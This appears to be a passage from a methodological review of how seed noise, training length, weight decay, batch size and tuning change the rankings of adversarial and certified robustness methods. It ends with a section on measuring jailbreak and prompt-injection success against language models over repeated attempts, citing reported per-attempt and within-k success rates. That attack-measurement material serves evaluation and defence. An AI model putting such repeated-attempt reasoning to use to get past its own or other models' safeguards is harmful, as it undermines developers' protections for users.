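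A standard deviation of 28.9 points requires the networks' provable limits to shift by only about 0.001, which is 14% of 0.007. Networks whose limits differ by that much would look completely different when tested at 0.007, but nearly identical at a perturbation size so small that they all pass or so large that they all fail. The result is better described as moderate variation in how large a perturbation each network can withstand, magnified by the perturbation size chosen for the test.

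The curve is steep when a network's images all lose their certificates at about the same perturbation size. If the images differ more from each other than the networks do, a shift moves fewer images across the limit and the score changes less. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) found this second pattern in MNIST networks trained with five seeds, where the distance to adversarial examples varied less across seeds for a single image than across images within one network.

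The comparison with clean accuracy is also a little unfair, because every run stopped at the same test accuracy, which kept differences in clean accuracy small. No similar rule limited the variation in certified accuracy.

The statistical test for the Mars networks is weaker than it looks. Le and Cao used a chi-square test to check whether the true standard deviation exceeds the published gains. The observed standard deviation of 11.8 points was significantly larger than the second-highest gain, 8.5 points (p = 0.046), but not the highest, 9.85 points (p = 0.17). But 11.8 was the largest of six standard deviations, one for each perturbation limit, and the p-value doesn't account for that selection. At the other five limits, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is smaller than five of the eleven published gains.

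Their result shows that ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy can differ enormously in how much a verifier can prove about them, so anyone who verifies such networks, for example in aviation or medicine, should verify the particular network they will deploy. The result does not show how much certifiably trained networks vary.

### Networks trained to be certified

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) measured this directly in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of six certified training methods that all use interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP calculates the range of values each layer can produce when the pixels vary within the allowed limits. For example, if a tiny network computes $2 - \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs lie between −1 and 1, then the sum lies between −2 and 2, the maximum lies between 0 and 2, and so the output lies between 0 and 2. Certified training uses these ranges to bound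 the worst possible loss, and minimises that bound or a close substitute for it.

Mao and colleagues trained each of six methods with three seeds in five settings and certified the networks on the full test or validation set. The table gives the range of the methods' standard deviations and the gaps between their mean scores.

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Standard deviations (points) | Best minus second-best (points) | Best minus worst (points) |
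|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.09–0.68 | 0.04 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.18–0.62 | 0.09 | 2.83 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.19–0.42 | 5.46 | 7.62 |

Three seeds give a very rough standard deviation for any one method, but the twelve CIFAR-10 estimates can be pooled. If the true standard deviation is the same for all twelve, it is about 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from 0.30 to 0.54. That is more than Gowal and colleagues' 0.23 for adversarial training, but about one seventieth of 28.9.

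The benchmark includes methods introduced by at least two of the eleven surveyed papers. CROWN-IBP has the largest claimed gain in the survey, 9.85 points, and its standard deviation in the benchmark never exceeded 0.58 points. SABR's claimed gain was 7.26 points, and its standard deviation never exceeded 0.62. The benchmark uses improved versions of both methods, so the comparison isn't exact, but variation between seeds clearly can't account for gains that large. Even the smallest gain in the survey, 2.04 points, is about five times the pooled standard deviation.

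However, the survey recorded only the largest improvement in each paper, and run-to-run variation could more easily account for smaller ones. In three of the five settings, the gap between the best two methods is smaller than the standard deviation of either. In the benchmark's main table, which uses one fixed seed, MTL-IBP ranks first on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 35.41% and another method, STAPS, ranks fifth with 35.11%. Averaged over three seeds, STAPS ranks first with 35.32% and MTL-IBP second with 35.23%, but these gaps are too small for either ranking to mean much.

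According to Mao and colleagues, the earlier papers ran three seeds and reported only the best result. The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or about 0.33 points using the pooled CIFAR-10 standard deviation. If both results in a comparison are the best of three, the bias mostly cancels, but a later paper that reports averages will be at a disadvantage of about a third of a point.

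The number of borderline images probably explains much of the difference from Le and Cao's MNIST results. On MNIST at 0.3, all six methods' networks were certified on the same 9,180 of 10,000 images, and none were certified on another 452. The outcome for the remaining 368 depended on the network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 3,339 images were borderline in this way, and the standard deviations were correspondingly larger.

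Certification also depends on how easily a verifier can analyse a network. In the same benchmark, MNIST networks trained with PGD kept 98.97% accuracy under attack at a limit of 0.1, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, given 1,000 seconds for each. A low certified score can therefore mean that a network is hard to analyse or that it is easy to fool. Le and Cao do not report accuracy under attack, so it is unclear how much of their spread reflects differences in robustness.

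### Repeated runs of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains certificates in another way. It adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and outputs the class that the network predicts most often. If the correct class wins with probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the prediction is provably stable within an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is about 0.64. Papers often report the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as zero.

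Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022), in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness*, used single runs in their main tables because earlier papers had found the average certified radius stable across runs. They checked this by training seven methods with five seeds each. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma = 0.5$, their own method averaged 0.7525 ± 0.0028 and the strongest rival, SmoothMix, averaged 0.7362 ± 0.0063. The difference of 0.0163 is more than five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

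The same check shows that judging older methods by single runs is risky. In the main table, a method called MACER is slightly ahead of SmoothAdv, with a radius of 0.691 against 0.684. Over five seeds, SmoothAdv leads 0.7009 to 0.6698, a difference of more than four standard errors. Some of this reversal may have other causes, since the five-seed experiment used 2,000 test images instead of 10,000 and the main table used released models where possible.

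The standard deviations on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.0028 for the new method to 0.0209 for stability training, one of the oldest baselines. When a paper reports repeated trials only for its own method, as in Cho and colleagues' table, readers have to assume that the baselines vary by the same amount, and that assumption could be wrong by a large factor.

### Training that suddenly fails

Run-to-run variation can also be large when a training method fails in some runs. The best-known case is catastrophic overfitting, which affects fast adversarial training with a single attack step. The network develops gradient masking against the one-step attack, so the training loss keeps improving while accuracy under a multi-step attack such as PGD can fall to nearly zero within a few epochs. Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven attack steps often produces networks with misleading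 gradients unless researchers take special care.

If some runs fail and others succeed, the mean describes neither group. Suppose four runs reach 45% robust accuracy and a fifth collapses to 0%. The mean is 36% and the standard deviation is 20 points, but no run scored near 36%. Readers would learn more from being told that one run in five failed and the others reached 45%.

Five runs can easily miss a method's failures, as they can with the reinforcement-learning systems that sometimes failed outright. A method that fails 45% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding in all five runs. With twenty runs, a method that fails about 14% of the time has the same chance of showing no failures.

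In *DEVIATE*, Pham, Kim and colleagues (2021) built a tool that repeats training runs automatically and tried it on published code for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They used FGSM, a one-step attack, and fixed the random seed, so the remaining differences came from the software and hardware. Across eight supposedly identical runs of a 32-layer residual network, accuracy under FGSM differed by up to 5.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Clean accuracy differed by up to 2.0 points.

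The 5.1 points would be worrying for adversarial training if these networks had been robust, but their accuracy under PGD was below 0.1%. The FGSM scores alone were reason for suspicion, because they averaged 93.6%, above the average clean accuracy of 87.8%. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack should never make a network more accurate.

Pham and colleagues also compared these networks with a wider design, which averaged 96.2% under FGSM. The wider networks scored significantly higher (p < 0.05), with a very large effect size. The paper points out that training each design only once might have shown a gap of just 0.2 points, if the run had produced the best narrow network and the worst wide one. This is a good argument for repeating runs. But the wider networks also scored below 0.1% under PGD, so the repeated runs and the significance test established a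 difference in a score that did not reflect real robustness.

The experiment therefore can't show how much PGD training varies, and the ten networks of Gowal and colleagues are much better evidence on that.

### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

If one of five networks scores half a point above the others, it may be a better network, or its strengths may happen to suit this set of test images. The distinction matters to anyone who plans to train several networks and deploy the best.

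Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 seeds, without adversarial training. Clean accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard calls the extreme seeds black swans and notes that the 1.82-point gap between the best and worst would often be enough to get a paper published.

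The extremes are about what a normal distribution predicts. Among 10,000 normally distributed scores, the highest and lowest are on average 7.7 standard deviations apart, or 1.77 points here. A researcher who tries only a handful of seeds is very unlikely to find one that extreme. But Picard points out that researchers who keep adjusting a model and retraining it are also trying new seeds without meaning to, even if none of the adjustments makes any difference.

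Picard's experiment can't show whether some seeds are intrinsically better than others, because it had no second set of test images. Picard also concludes that some are, because the spread did not shrink when training continued after accuracy had levelled off. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) compared seeds across two sets of test data for clean accuracy. As Le and Cao summarise the result, seeds that did better on one set did no better on average on the other, with a correlation of only 3.1%. Nearly all of the variation between seeds therefore came from how well each network happened to suit the particular test images.

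Picard's ImageNet results fit this explanation. The standard ImageNet evaluation set has 50,000 images instead of 10,000, and the standard deviation over 50 seeds was only about 0.1 points. If the spread comes from the finite set of images, five times as many images should reduce the standard deviation from 0.23 to 0.10 points. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, because the ImageNet networks all started from pretrained weights, which also reduces variation.

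The split-half correlations for certified accuracy in Le and Cao's table support a different conclusion. On MNIST they were at least 96.6%, so the networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other. A lucky seed there produced a better network, at least as measured by the verifier. On the Mars images the correlations ranged from 31.1% to 83.4%, and Le and Cao conclude that selecting the best seed may not produce a network that does better on new data.

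The Mars correlations are low partly because each half has only 50 images. Let $V$ be the variance of the real differences between networks and $N$ the variance that comes from the choice of images in one half. The expected correlation between the halves is

$$r = \frac{V}{V+N}$$

At the lowest value, $r = 0.311$, $V$ is about 0.45 times $N$. With 1,000 images in each half, $N$ would be 20 times smaller and the correlation would rise to about 0.90, so even this result is compatible with real and lasting differences between the networks. The estimate is also very imprecise, because with only ten networks its 95% interval runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

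It is unclear which pattern holds for robust accuracy under attack. If two networks from the same recipe disagree on 10% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of 0.22 points, even if they are equally robust on images in general. Gowal and colleagues observed 0.23 points across ten networks. The 10% is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, the ten networks may have been almost equally robust, and choosing the best of them would have gained almost nothing. Averaging would still help comparisons on the standard test images, because it also reduces this chance variation.

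### The missing measurements

To learn whether the differences between networks are real, researchers would need to train at least 20 networks with each of several leading methods, publish the result for every test image, and compare the results on two halves of 5,000 images. The same data would show how often networks disagree, whether any runs fail outright, and whether older methods vary more than new ones.

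For certified training, the experiment should cover a range of perturbation limits, so that a steep part of the curve can't dominate the result. It should also include ordinary networks like Le and Cao's and report accuracy under attack next to certified accuracy. If the ordinary networks' accuracy under attack varied as much as their certified accuracy, the 28.9-point spread would reflect real differences in robustness. If it varied much less, most of the spread would come from the verifier.

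Some of these repeated trials would take little computing time. Based on the times Mao and colleagues report, training and certifying 20 IBP networks for MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.1 would take about 26 hours on one GPU. Doing the same for 20 MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 would take about 71 days, nearly all of it for certification.

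## Whether learning rate, epochs and other fixed settings change which method wins

Repeated runs of one recipe mostly differ by a few tenths of a point, while a change of training settings can move robust accuracy by several points. That alone doesn't make a comparison unfair, because a poor setting that costs two methods the same amount leaves the gap between them unchanged. Let $D$ be method A's lead over method B when each has its best settings, and let $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ be the accuracy that each loses under the settings the researchers actually used. The results table will then show a lead of

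$$D_{\text{shown}} = D - (\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

If method A is truly 1 point better than method B, a shared learning rate that lowers A's score by 3 points and B's by 1 will make B look 1 point better.

### How long each method trains

Plain PGD training lost about eight points of robust accuracy after its best checkpoint, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. They trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked soon after the first cut, and robust error then rose from 43.2% to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. Meanwhile, the loss on perturbed training images kept falling and clean test accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so only a robustness test on images outside the training set would have revealed the decline.

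The same thing happened on every dataset they tried. The drop from the best checkpoint to the end of training was 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 points on ImageNet, where they continued training a network that another group had released.

TRADES, the method they compared with plain PGD training, adds its penalty for changed predictions to the ordinary loss on clean images:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big)$$

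The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The TRADES paper describes training for 100 epochs, with learning-rate cuts after epochs 75 and 90, but the published code stops after epoch 76, one epoch past the first cut. When Rice and colleagues ran all 100 epochs, the checkpoint just after that cut was the best.

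The original epoch count for TRADES therefore already includes early stopping. A later paper that keeps every method's original epoch count will compare TRADES near its peak with plain PGD training long after its peak, so the winner depends on which checkpoints the researchers compare.

| Checkpoints compared | Plain PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original epochs (200 and 76) | 48.6 | 56.6 | TRADES by 8.0 |
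| End of 200 epochs for both | 48.6 | 49.4 | TRADES by 0.8 |
| Best checkpoint for both | 56.8 | 55.0 | Plain by 1.8 |

These scores mix two implementations of PGD, one from the TRADES code and a slightly stronger one by Rice and colleagues, so differences of about a point don't mean much. When both methods were tested with the TRADES version, the early-stopped network trained with plain PGD scored 57.7%, 1.1 points above the published 56.6% for TRADES.

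Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoints by accuracy on the test images, which could have inflated the scores. They checked this on a smaller network by setting aside 1,000 training images for validation. The checkpoint chosen on those images scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen by test accuracy. The inflation was small, probably because neighbouring checkpoints of one run make mostly the same mistakes, so picking the luckiest one raises the score only slightly.

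With early stopping for both methods, Gowal and colleagues measured a 1.11-point lead for TRADES over plain PGD training, which they present as contradicting Rice and colleagues. The lead appeared only under their stronger set of attacks. Against 40-step PGD, the two methods tied, with 53.87% for plain PGD training and 53.85% for TRADES, so the two studies are closer than Gowal and colleagues suggest.

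Giving all methods the same number of epochs can also favour some methods over others. Gowal and colleagues varied how long they ran plain PGD training, with early stopping in every run, on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

| Epochs | CIFAR-10 alone (%) | With extra images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.25 | – |
| 100 | 49.89 | 53.20 |
| 200 | 50.80 | 57.37 |
| 400 | 50.16 | 58.41 |
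| 800 | – | 56.98 |

A shared limit of 200 epochs suits training on CIFAR-10 alone but lowers the score by 1.04 points when training uses extra images. That drop happens to equal the lead of TRADES over plain PGD training with the extra images. Early stopping can't fix this, because it can only discard epochs after the peak. In these experiments the first learning-rate cut came halfway through training, so shorter runs also cut the learning rate earlier.

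Fast methods can lose even more accuracy when the number of epochs was chosen for another method. Rice and colleagues reached 46.8% robust accuracy at the end of training with one-step attacks, a learning rate that rises and then falls, and 50 epochs. One-step training with the usual 200-epoch schedule peaked at 46.3% and ended at 40.2%. A paper that used the 200-epoch schedule for fairness and reported the last checkpoint would understate the method's robust accuracy by more than 6 points.

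### Learning rate, schedule and batch size

Copying a learning rate is less risky if the value is roughly right. Rice and colleagues varied the starting learning rate for a small residual network and recorded the best robust accuracy of each run.

| Starting learning rate | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best robust accuracy (%) | 52.6 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 51.3 | 49.0 |

Lowering the usual learning rate of 0.1 by a fifth made no difference, but tripling it lowered the score by 2.0 points and multiplying it by five lowered it by 4.3. The rate after the first cut had a similar effect. The usual value of 0.01 gave 53.3% and 0.006 gave 54.0%, though a gain that small could be due to chance. Two methods can safely share a learning rate if their best rates are close together, but not if those rates differ by a factor of five.

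The shape of the learning rate schedule can change how much a method appears to help. Gowal and colleagues compared their stepwise schedule with a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate smoothly to zero. On CIFAR-10 alone, the cosine schedule scored 47.49%, 3.3 points less than the stepwise one. With extra images it scored 57.87%, half a point less. The measured gain from extra images was therefore 7.6 points with the stepwise schedule and 10.4 with the cosine schedule, even though each comparison held the schedule fixed. For their largest network, trained with extra images and an average of the weights over time, the cosine schedule was slightly better.

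Batch size is easy to overlook because the usual note about learning rates and epochs doesn't mention it. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs with four batch sizes, first with the learning rate fixed at 0.1 and then with it scaled in proportion to the batch size. The table gives accuracy against 10-step PGD.

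| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate fixed at 0.1 (%) | 54.69 | 56.60 | 52.90 | 50.17 |
| Learning rate scaled (%) | 54.86 | 56.60 | 56.09 | 55.49 |

With 50,000 training images, 110 epochs come to about 43,000 weight updates at a batch size of 128 but only about 10,700 at 512. If the learning rate is unchanged, the weights move much less over training. Raising the batch size to 512 to use a larger GPU would lower robust accuracy by 6.4 points, and scaling the learning rate would recover 5.3 of them. Researchers who left it unscaled could still truthfully write that they kept the learning rate and epochs of the original paper. They could not detect the problem from clean accuracy, which was 86.29% with the fixed rate and 86.47% with the scaled one.

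### Weight decay and the order of two methods

Pang and colleagues also collected the settings used in 21 papers on adversarial training. They could find some of these settings only in the published code. Epochs ranged from 30 to 300, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and most starting learning rates from 0.01 to 0.3. Nine papers used a weight decay of 0.0002, eight used 0.0005 and four used 0.0001. Pang and colleagues think the use of 0.0002 spread from the code of Mądry and colleagues.

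They then measured how much this choice matters. Most of their results appear to be single runs. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for the same wide network. Free and fast adversarial training both need less computation, free by reusing gradient computations and fast by taking a single attack step. The "mode" is the setting used during attack generation in training for batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal values. The layer uses statistics of the current batch in train mode and averages stored from earlier batches in eval mode.

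| Method | Weight decay 0.0002 (%) | Weight decay 0.0005 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, train mode | 48.72 | 52.19 | 3.47 |
| TRADES, train mode | 50.94 | 53.83 | 2.89 |
| TRADES, eval mode | 51.54 | 53.80 | 2.26 |
| Free adversarial training, train mode | 44.24 | 45.66 | 1.42 |
| Fast adversarial training, train mode | 42.99 | 44.06 | 1.07 |

All the methods do better with the larger value, but plain PGD training gains over three times as much from it as fast adversarial training does. The smaller value would therefore make the fast method look closer to plain PGD training than it is.

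Stopping too late does not fully explain the effect of weight decay. Networks with small weight decay overfit earlier, so Pang and colleagues also cut these networks' learning rate much sooner, after 40 and 45 epochs. Their clean accuracy then matched that of the network with a weight decay of 0.0005, but their robust accuracy was still lower.

These differences can reverse the ranking of the two best-known methods. Rice and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005 and train mode for plain PGD training, while the original TRADES code used 0.0002 and eval mode. With those settings, plain PGD training wins by 52.19% to 51.54%. TRADES wins by about 2 points in both comparisons where the methods share settings. The results are 53.80% to 51.93% with 0.0005 and eval mode, and 50.94% to 48.72% with 0.0002 and train mode.

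Seed noise is unlikely to explain the change. If the difference between two single runs again has a standard deviation of about 0.33 points, plain PGD training's 0.65-point lead is about two standard deviations and could be luck, but TRADES's 1.87-point lead is more than five. Pang and colleagues also trained TRADES on five seeds with a weight decay of 0.0005 and eval mode. These runs averaged 53.94%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, which is close to the single-run result.

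A stronger reason to doubt the reversal is that the model released with the TRADES paper scores higher than the version Pang and colleagues retrained with the original weight decay. With perturbations limited to 0.031, the rounded-down version of 8/255 used in the TRADES code, the released model scores 53.08% and the retrained one 51.85%. Training length may explain the 1.2-point gap, since Pang and colleagues describe 110 epochs for all their models and the TRADES code stops after 76. Rounding the limit down raises the score by about a third of a point, judging by their five-seed averages of 54.28% at 0.031 and 53.94% at 8/255. The released model would therefore score about 52.7% at 8/255, half a point ahead of plain PGD training. The mismatch in weight decay still hides most of TRADES's lead, but probably not all of it.

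A similar mismatch affected the public AutoAttack ranking of the time. The newer method self-adaptive training, which used a weight decay of 0.0005, scored 53.34% at a limit of 0.031, slightly ahead of the released TRADES model. TRADES retrained with the same weight decay averaged 54.28% over five seeds. Both networks had the same design, so the newer method's lead seems to have come from its better weight decay, though the ranking included only one run of self-adaptive training.

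Using the same value for every method can also make a comparison unfair if the methods need different ones. Pang and colleagues tested eight activation functions, the simple nonlinear functions applied between a network's layers. Four did much worse with the usual weight decay of 0.0005, so they used a tenth of that value for those four. Keeping 0.0005 for all eight would have understated how well those four perform.

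Tuning only one of the methods being compared can hide a real difference between them. Gowal and colleagues tried training with attacks that could make slightly larger changes than the test limit, which stayed at 8/255.

| Limit during training | Plain PGD training (%) | TRADES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65 | 52.80 |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81 | 52.50 |

With the usual limit for both methods, TRADES leads plain PGD training by 1.11 points. Tuning the limit only for plain PGD training shrinks the lead to 0.10 points, and tuning it for both raises it back to 0.99. With extra images, TRADES gains nothing from a larger limit, and tuning both methods reduces its lead from 1.04 to 0.68 points.

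### Tuned baselines in certified training

Mao and colleagues found that researchers in certified training had systematically undertuned their methods, since a modest search beat earlier published scores. Researchers had also copied those scores from papers that used different verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues corrected errors in the handling of batch normalisation and retuned every method.

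The oldest of their six methods is plain IBP training. One of the newest, MTL-IBP, mixes the IBP bound on the loss with the loss under a PGD attack:

$$L = (1-\tau)\,L_{\text{PGD}} + \tau\,L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The table gives the lead of MTL-IBP over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Dataset and perturbation limit | Published scores | After tuning, one seed | After tuning, mean of three seeds |
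|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 7.62 |

The two large leads shrank only modestly. In the other three settings, the published lead was about half a point and shrank by at least half. On MNIST at a limit of 0.3, IBP rose from 93.10% to 93.80% and MTL-IBP from 93.62% to 93.90%. The published settings had lowered the result of IBP, the older method, more than that of MTL-IBP, so the lead fell from 0.52 points to 0.10 once both were corrected.

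Most of IBP's improvement there seems to come from tuning hyperparameters. The corrected code scored 93.18% with the old settings, and tuning added the remaining 0.62 points. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of the correction and the tuning can't be separated cleanly, because the corrected code also made it possible to tune a setting that previously had to stay fixed.

The best values differed between methods. One tuned setting was the strength of $L_1$ regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. On MNIST at a limit of 0.1, the best strength was ten times larger for MTL-IBP than for three of the other methods.

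Mao and colleagues used the same learning rate for all methods and, for each dataset and limit, the same number of epochs. They fixed the two settings that robustness papers often mention and searched over the rest.

The tuned scores may be slightly too high. Mao and colleagues trained on the training images and certified on the evaluation images that earlier papers had used, and they describe no third set for choosing hyperparameters. They also tuned with one fixed seed. In 23 of the 30 combinations of method and setting, the score with that seed is higher than the average over three seeds, by about 0.23 points on average for CIFAR-10. One would expect this if the search had partly picked settings that happened to suit the seed. Measuring how far the settings also suit the particular images would require fresh images, because the repeated runs used the same ones.

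### What the tuning aims for

A search also needs a goal, and two reasonable goals can favour different settings. The published network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 trained with CROWN-IBP, a variant of IBP with tighter bounds, had 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy. The version tuned by Mao and colleagues has 67.60% and 57.11%. The tuned network is 3.1 points better on certified accuracy alone, but the published one has the higher sum of the two accuracies, 125.5 against 124.7.

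Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, found that researchers had used both goals. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy, MTL-IBP was tuned for the sum, and most other papers didn't disclose a goal. Two groups could therefore spend equal effort on tuning and still end up with networks that are hard to compare.

They solve this by comparing Pareto fronts. One network dominates another if it is at least as good in both clean and certified accuracy and better in one. A method's Pareto front is the set of its networks that none of its other networks dominate. The published and tuned CROWN-IBP networks could both belong to such a front. For plain IBP, the tuned network dominates the published one because it has higher clean accuracy (67.49% against 66.84%) and higher certified accuracy (55.99% against 52.85%).

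To find the fronts, Kaulen and colleagues gave each method the same search budget and searched over nearly every setting a researcher might tune, including the learning rate and the epochs at which it drops, which Mao and colleagues had held fixed. After each trial, a statistical model predicted which untried settings were most likely to extend the front. Fully certifying every trial would have taken too long, so they used a faster verifier that proves fewer cases during the search. They ran each search with three seeds and merged the results.

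Most methods had settings that outperformed their published results. Recent progress looked much smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially for larger perturbations. No method was best everywhere. SABR, which applies IBP to a small region around an adversarial example, generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger certified accuracy.

When both methods use a weight decay of 0.0005 and eval mode, TRADES has 1.87 points higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training but 1.90 points lower clean accuracy, so neither is better on both measures. Even with matched settings, which method is better depends partly on how much clean accuracy matters.

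The best learning rate can also depend on the kind of attack. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied two attacks that don't require seeing inside the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds adversarial examples for it and submits them to the real model. In a query attack, the attacker sends many inputs to the real model and uses the outputs to improve the next attempt. Lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while higher ones improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%.

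The proposed explanation is that a higher learning rate produces a smoother model, whose loss curves less as the input changes. Let $c$ be the amount by which the loss must rise before the model makes a mistake, $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, and $\sigma$ the largest curvature. A successful perturbation $\delta$ then has to satisfy

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \ge \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - 2\sigma\,\frac{c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

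With $c = 1$ and $\lVert g\rVert = 10$, a curvature of 10 guarantees that no perturbation smaller than 0.08 will work, while a curvature of 30 lowers that bound to 0.04. Smoothness therefore helps against query attacks, which search directly for a small perturbation that works. But attackers' substitute models are usually smooth too, and an adversarial example for one smooth model tends to work on another.

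The theory for transfer attacks is weaker. Greater curvature of the target model raises Zimmer and Karame's upper bound on the chance of a successful transfer, so their argument depends on a second effect, in which the gradients of the two models become less alike. The experiments are better evidence than the bound.

Zimmer and Karame present tuning as an alternative to adversarial training, so their percentages may not apply to adversarially trained networks. If the pattern does hold for those networks, a table that uses the same learning rate for every method could favour different methods under different attacks, and no single rate would be fair under every attack.

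### Tuning error and seed noise compared

Fixed settings limit an author's freedom to favour the new method, but TRADES and IBP show that the inherited values can be better tuned for one method than for another. The resulting errors are often much larger than the seed noise that remains with five runs per method, a standard error of about 0.15 points. Mismatched weight decay distorted the lead of TRADES by at least 1.3 points, and mismatched stopping points distorted it by more than 8. In certified training on MNIST, the distortions were smaller, at 0.3 to 0.5 points.

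Suppose unequal tuning distorts a lead by $b$ points and each method has $n$ runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. The typical error of the comparison is then

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.23$, going from one run to five reduces the error only from 1.05 to 1.01 points. With $b = 0.1$, it reduces the error from 0.34 to 0.18 points. Repeating runs therefore helps most after the tuning problem is mostly solved.

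Researchers could often compare methods more accurately with the same computation if they spent some of it on tuning. With ten training runs, they could train each of two methods on five seeds at fixed settings, or they could try three values of weight decay for each method and then train each one twice more at its best value. If the short search removes the tuning error, the lead measured under the second plan has a typical error of 0.23 points. The first plan is more accurate only if unequal tuning distorts the lead by less than about 0.18 points.

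Fixed settings are enough to compare two methods when the lead is much larger than any likely distortion. MTL-IBP's 8-point lead on TinyImageNet, for example, barely changed with tuning. They are also enough when earlier experiments show that both methods do best near the same values and that small changes to those values make little difference, as with starting learning rates between 0.08 and 0.1 in plain PGD training. If a new method uses its own paper's settings and wins by half a point against a baseline with settings from another paper, the comparison meets neither condition, no matter how many seeds were run.

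## Repeated attempts and comparisons of attack success on language models

Researchers who attack a language model seldom retrain it, because a large model costs too much to train five times and developers offer many models only as an online service. The target is one fixed set of weights, and a trial is one attempt to break it. Results still vary because the model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities it has calculated, so the same request can get a refusal the first time and a harmful answer the next. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to pick less probable words.

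A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer that the developer trained the model to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads while working for a user, such as an email. To test either attack, evaluators start with a list of goals, make one or more attempts at each, and use a judge to decide which attempts succeeded. The judge can be a person, a list of keywords or another language model.

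### Success within k attempts

Attack success rates come in at least three forms. Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed. Average success per goal is that share calculated separately for each goal and then averaged over goals. Success within $k$ attempts is the share of goals for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

The success rate per attempt and the average success rate per goal are equal if every goal gets the same number of attempts, but they can differ if the attacker stops after a success. Suppose an attacker succeeds on one goal at the first attempt and stops, then fails nine times on another. The success rate per attempt is 10%, while the average success rate per goal and the success rate within nine attempts are both 50%.

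If each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. When the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$P(\text{success within } k) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 1\%$, this gives 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The formula applies to one goal at a time. Suppose $p = 2\%$ for half the goals and attacks never succeed on the other half. The average is again 1%, but 392 attempts succeed on practically all of the first half, so success within 392 attempts is 50%, not the 98% that the formula gives for the average rate. If attempts are independent and goals differ in difficulty, putting an average rate into the formula always overstates the result.

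Published figures show how large the error can be. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula with $p = 4.7\%$ gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. A simple mixture, in which 63% of the cases had a success rate of 7.5% per attempt and the rest could not be broken, fits much better, giving 4.7%, 34% and 63%. Other mixtures would also fit, but no single rate common to all cases can fit all three figures.

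An evaluator who has recorded $n$ attempts at a goal, $c$ of them successful, doesn't need to assume a value of $p$. The chance that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the record include a success is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

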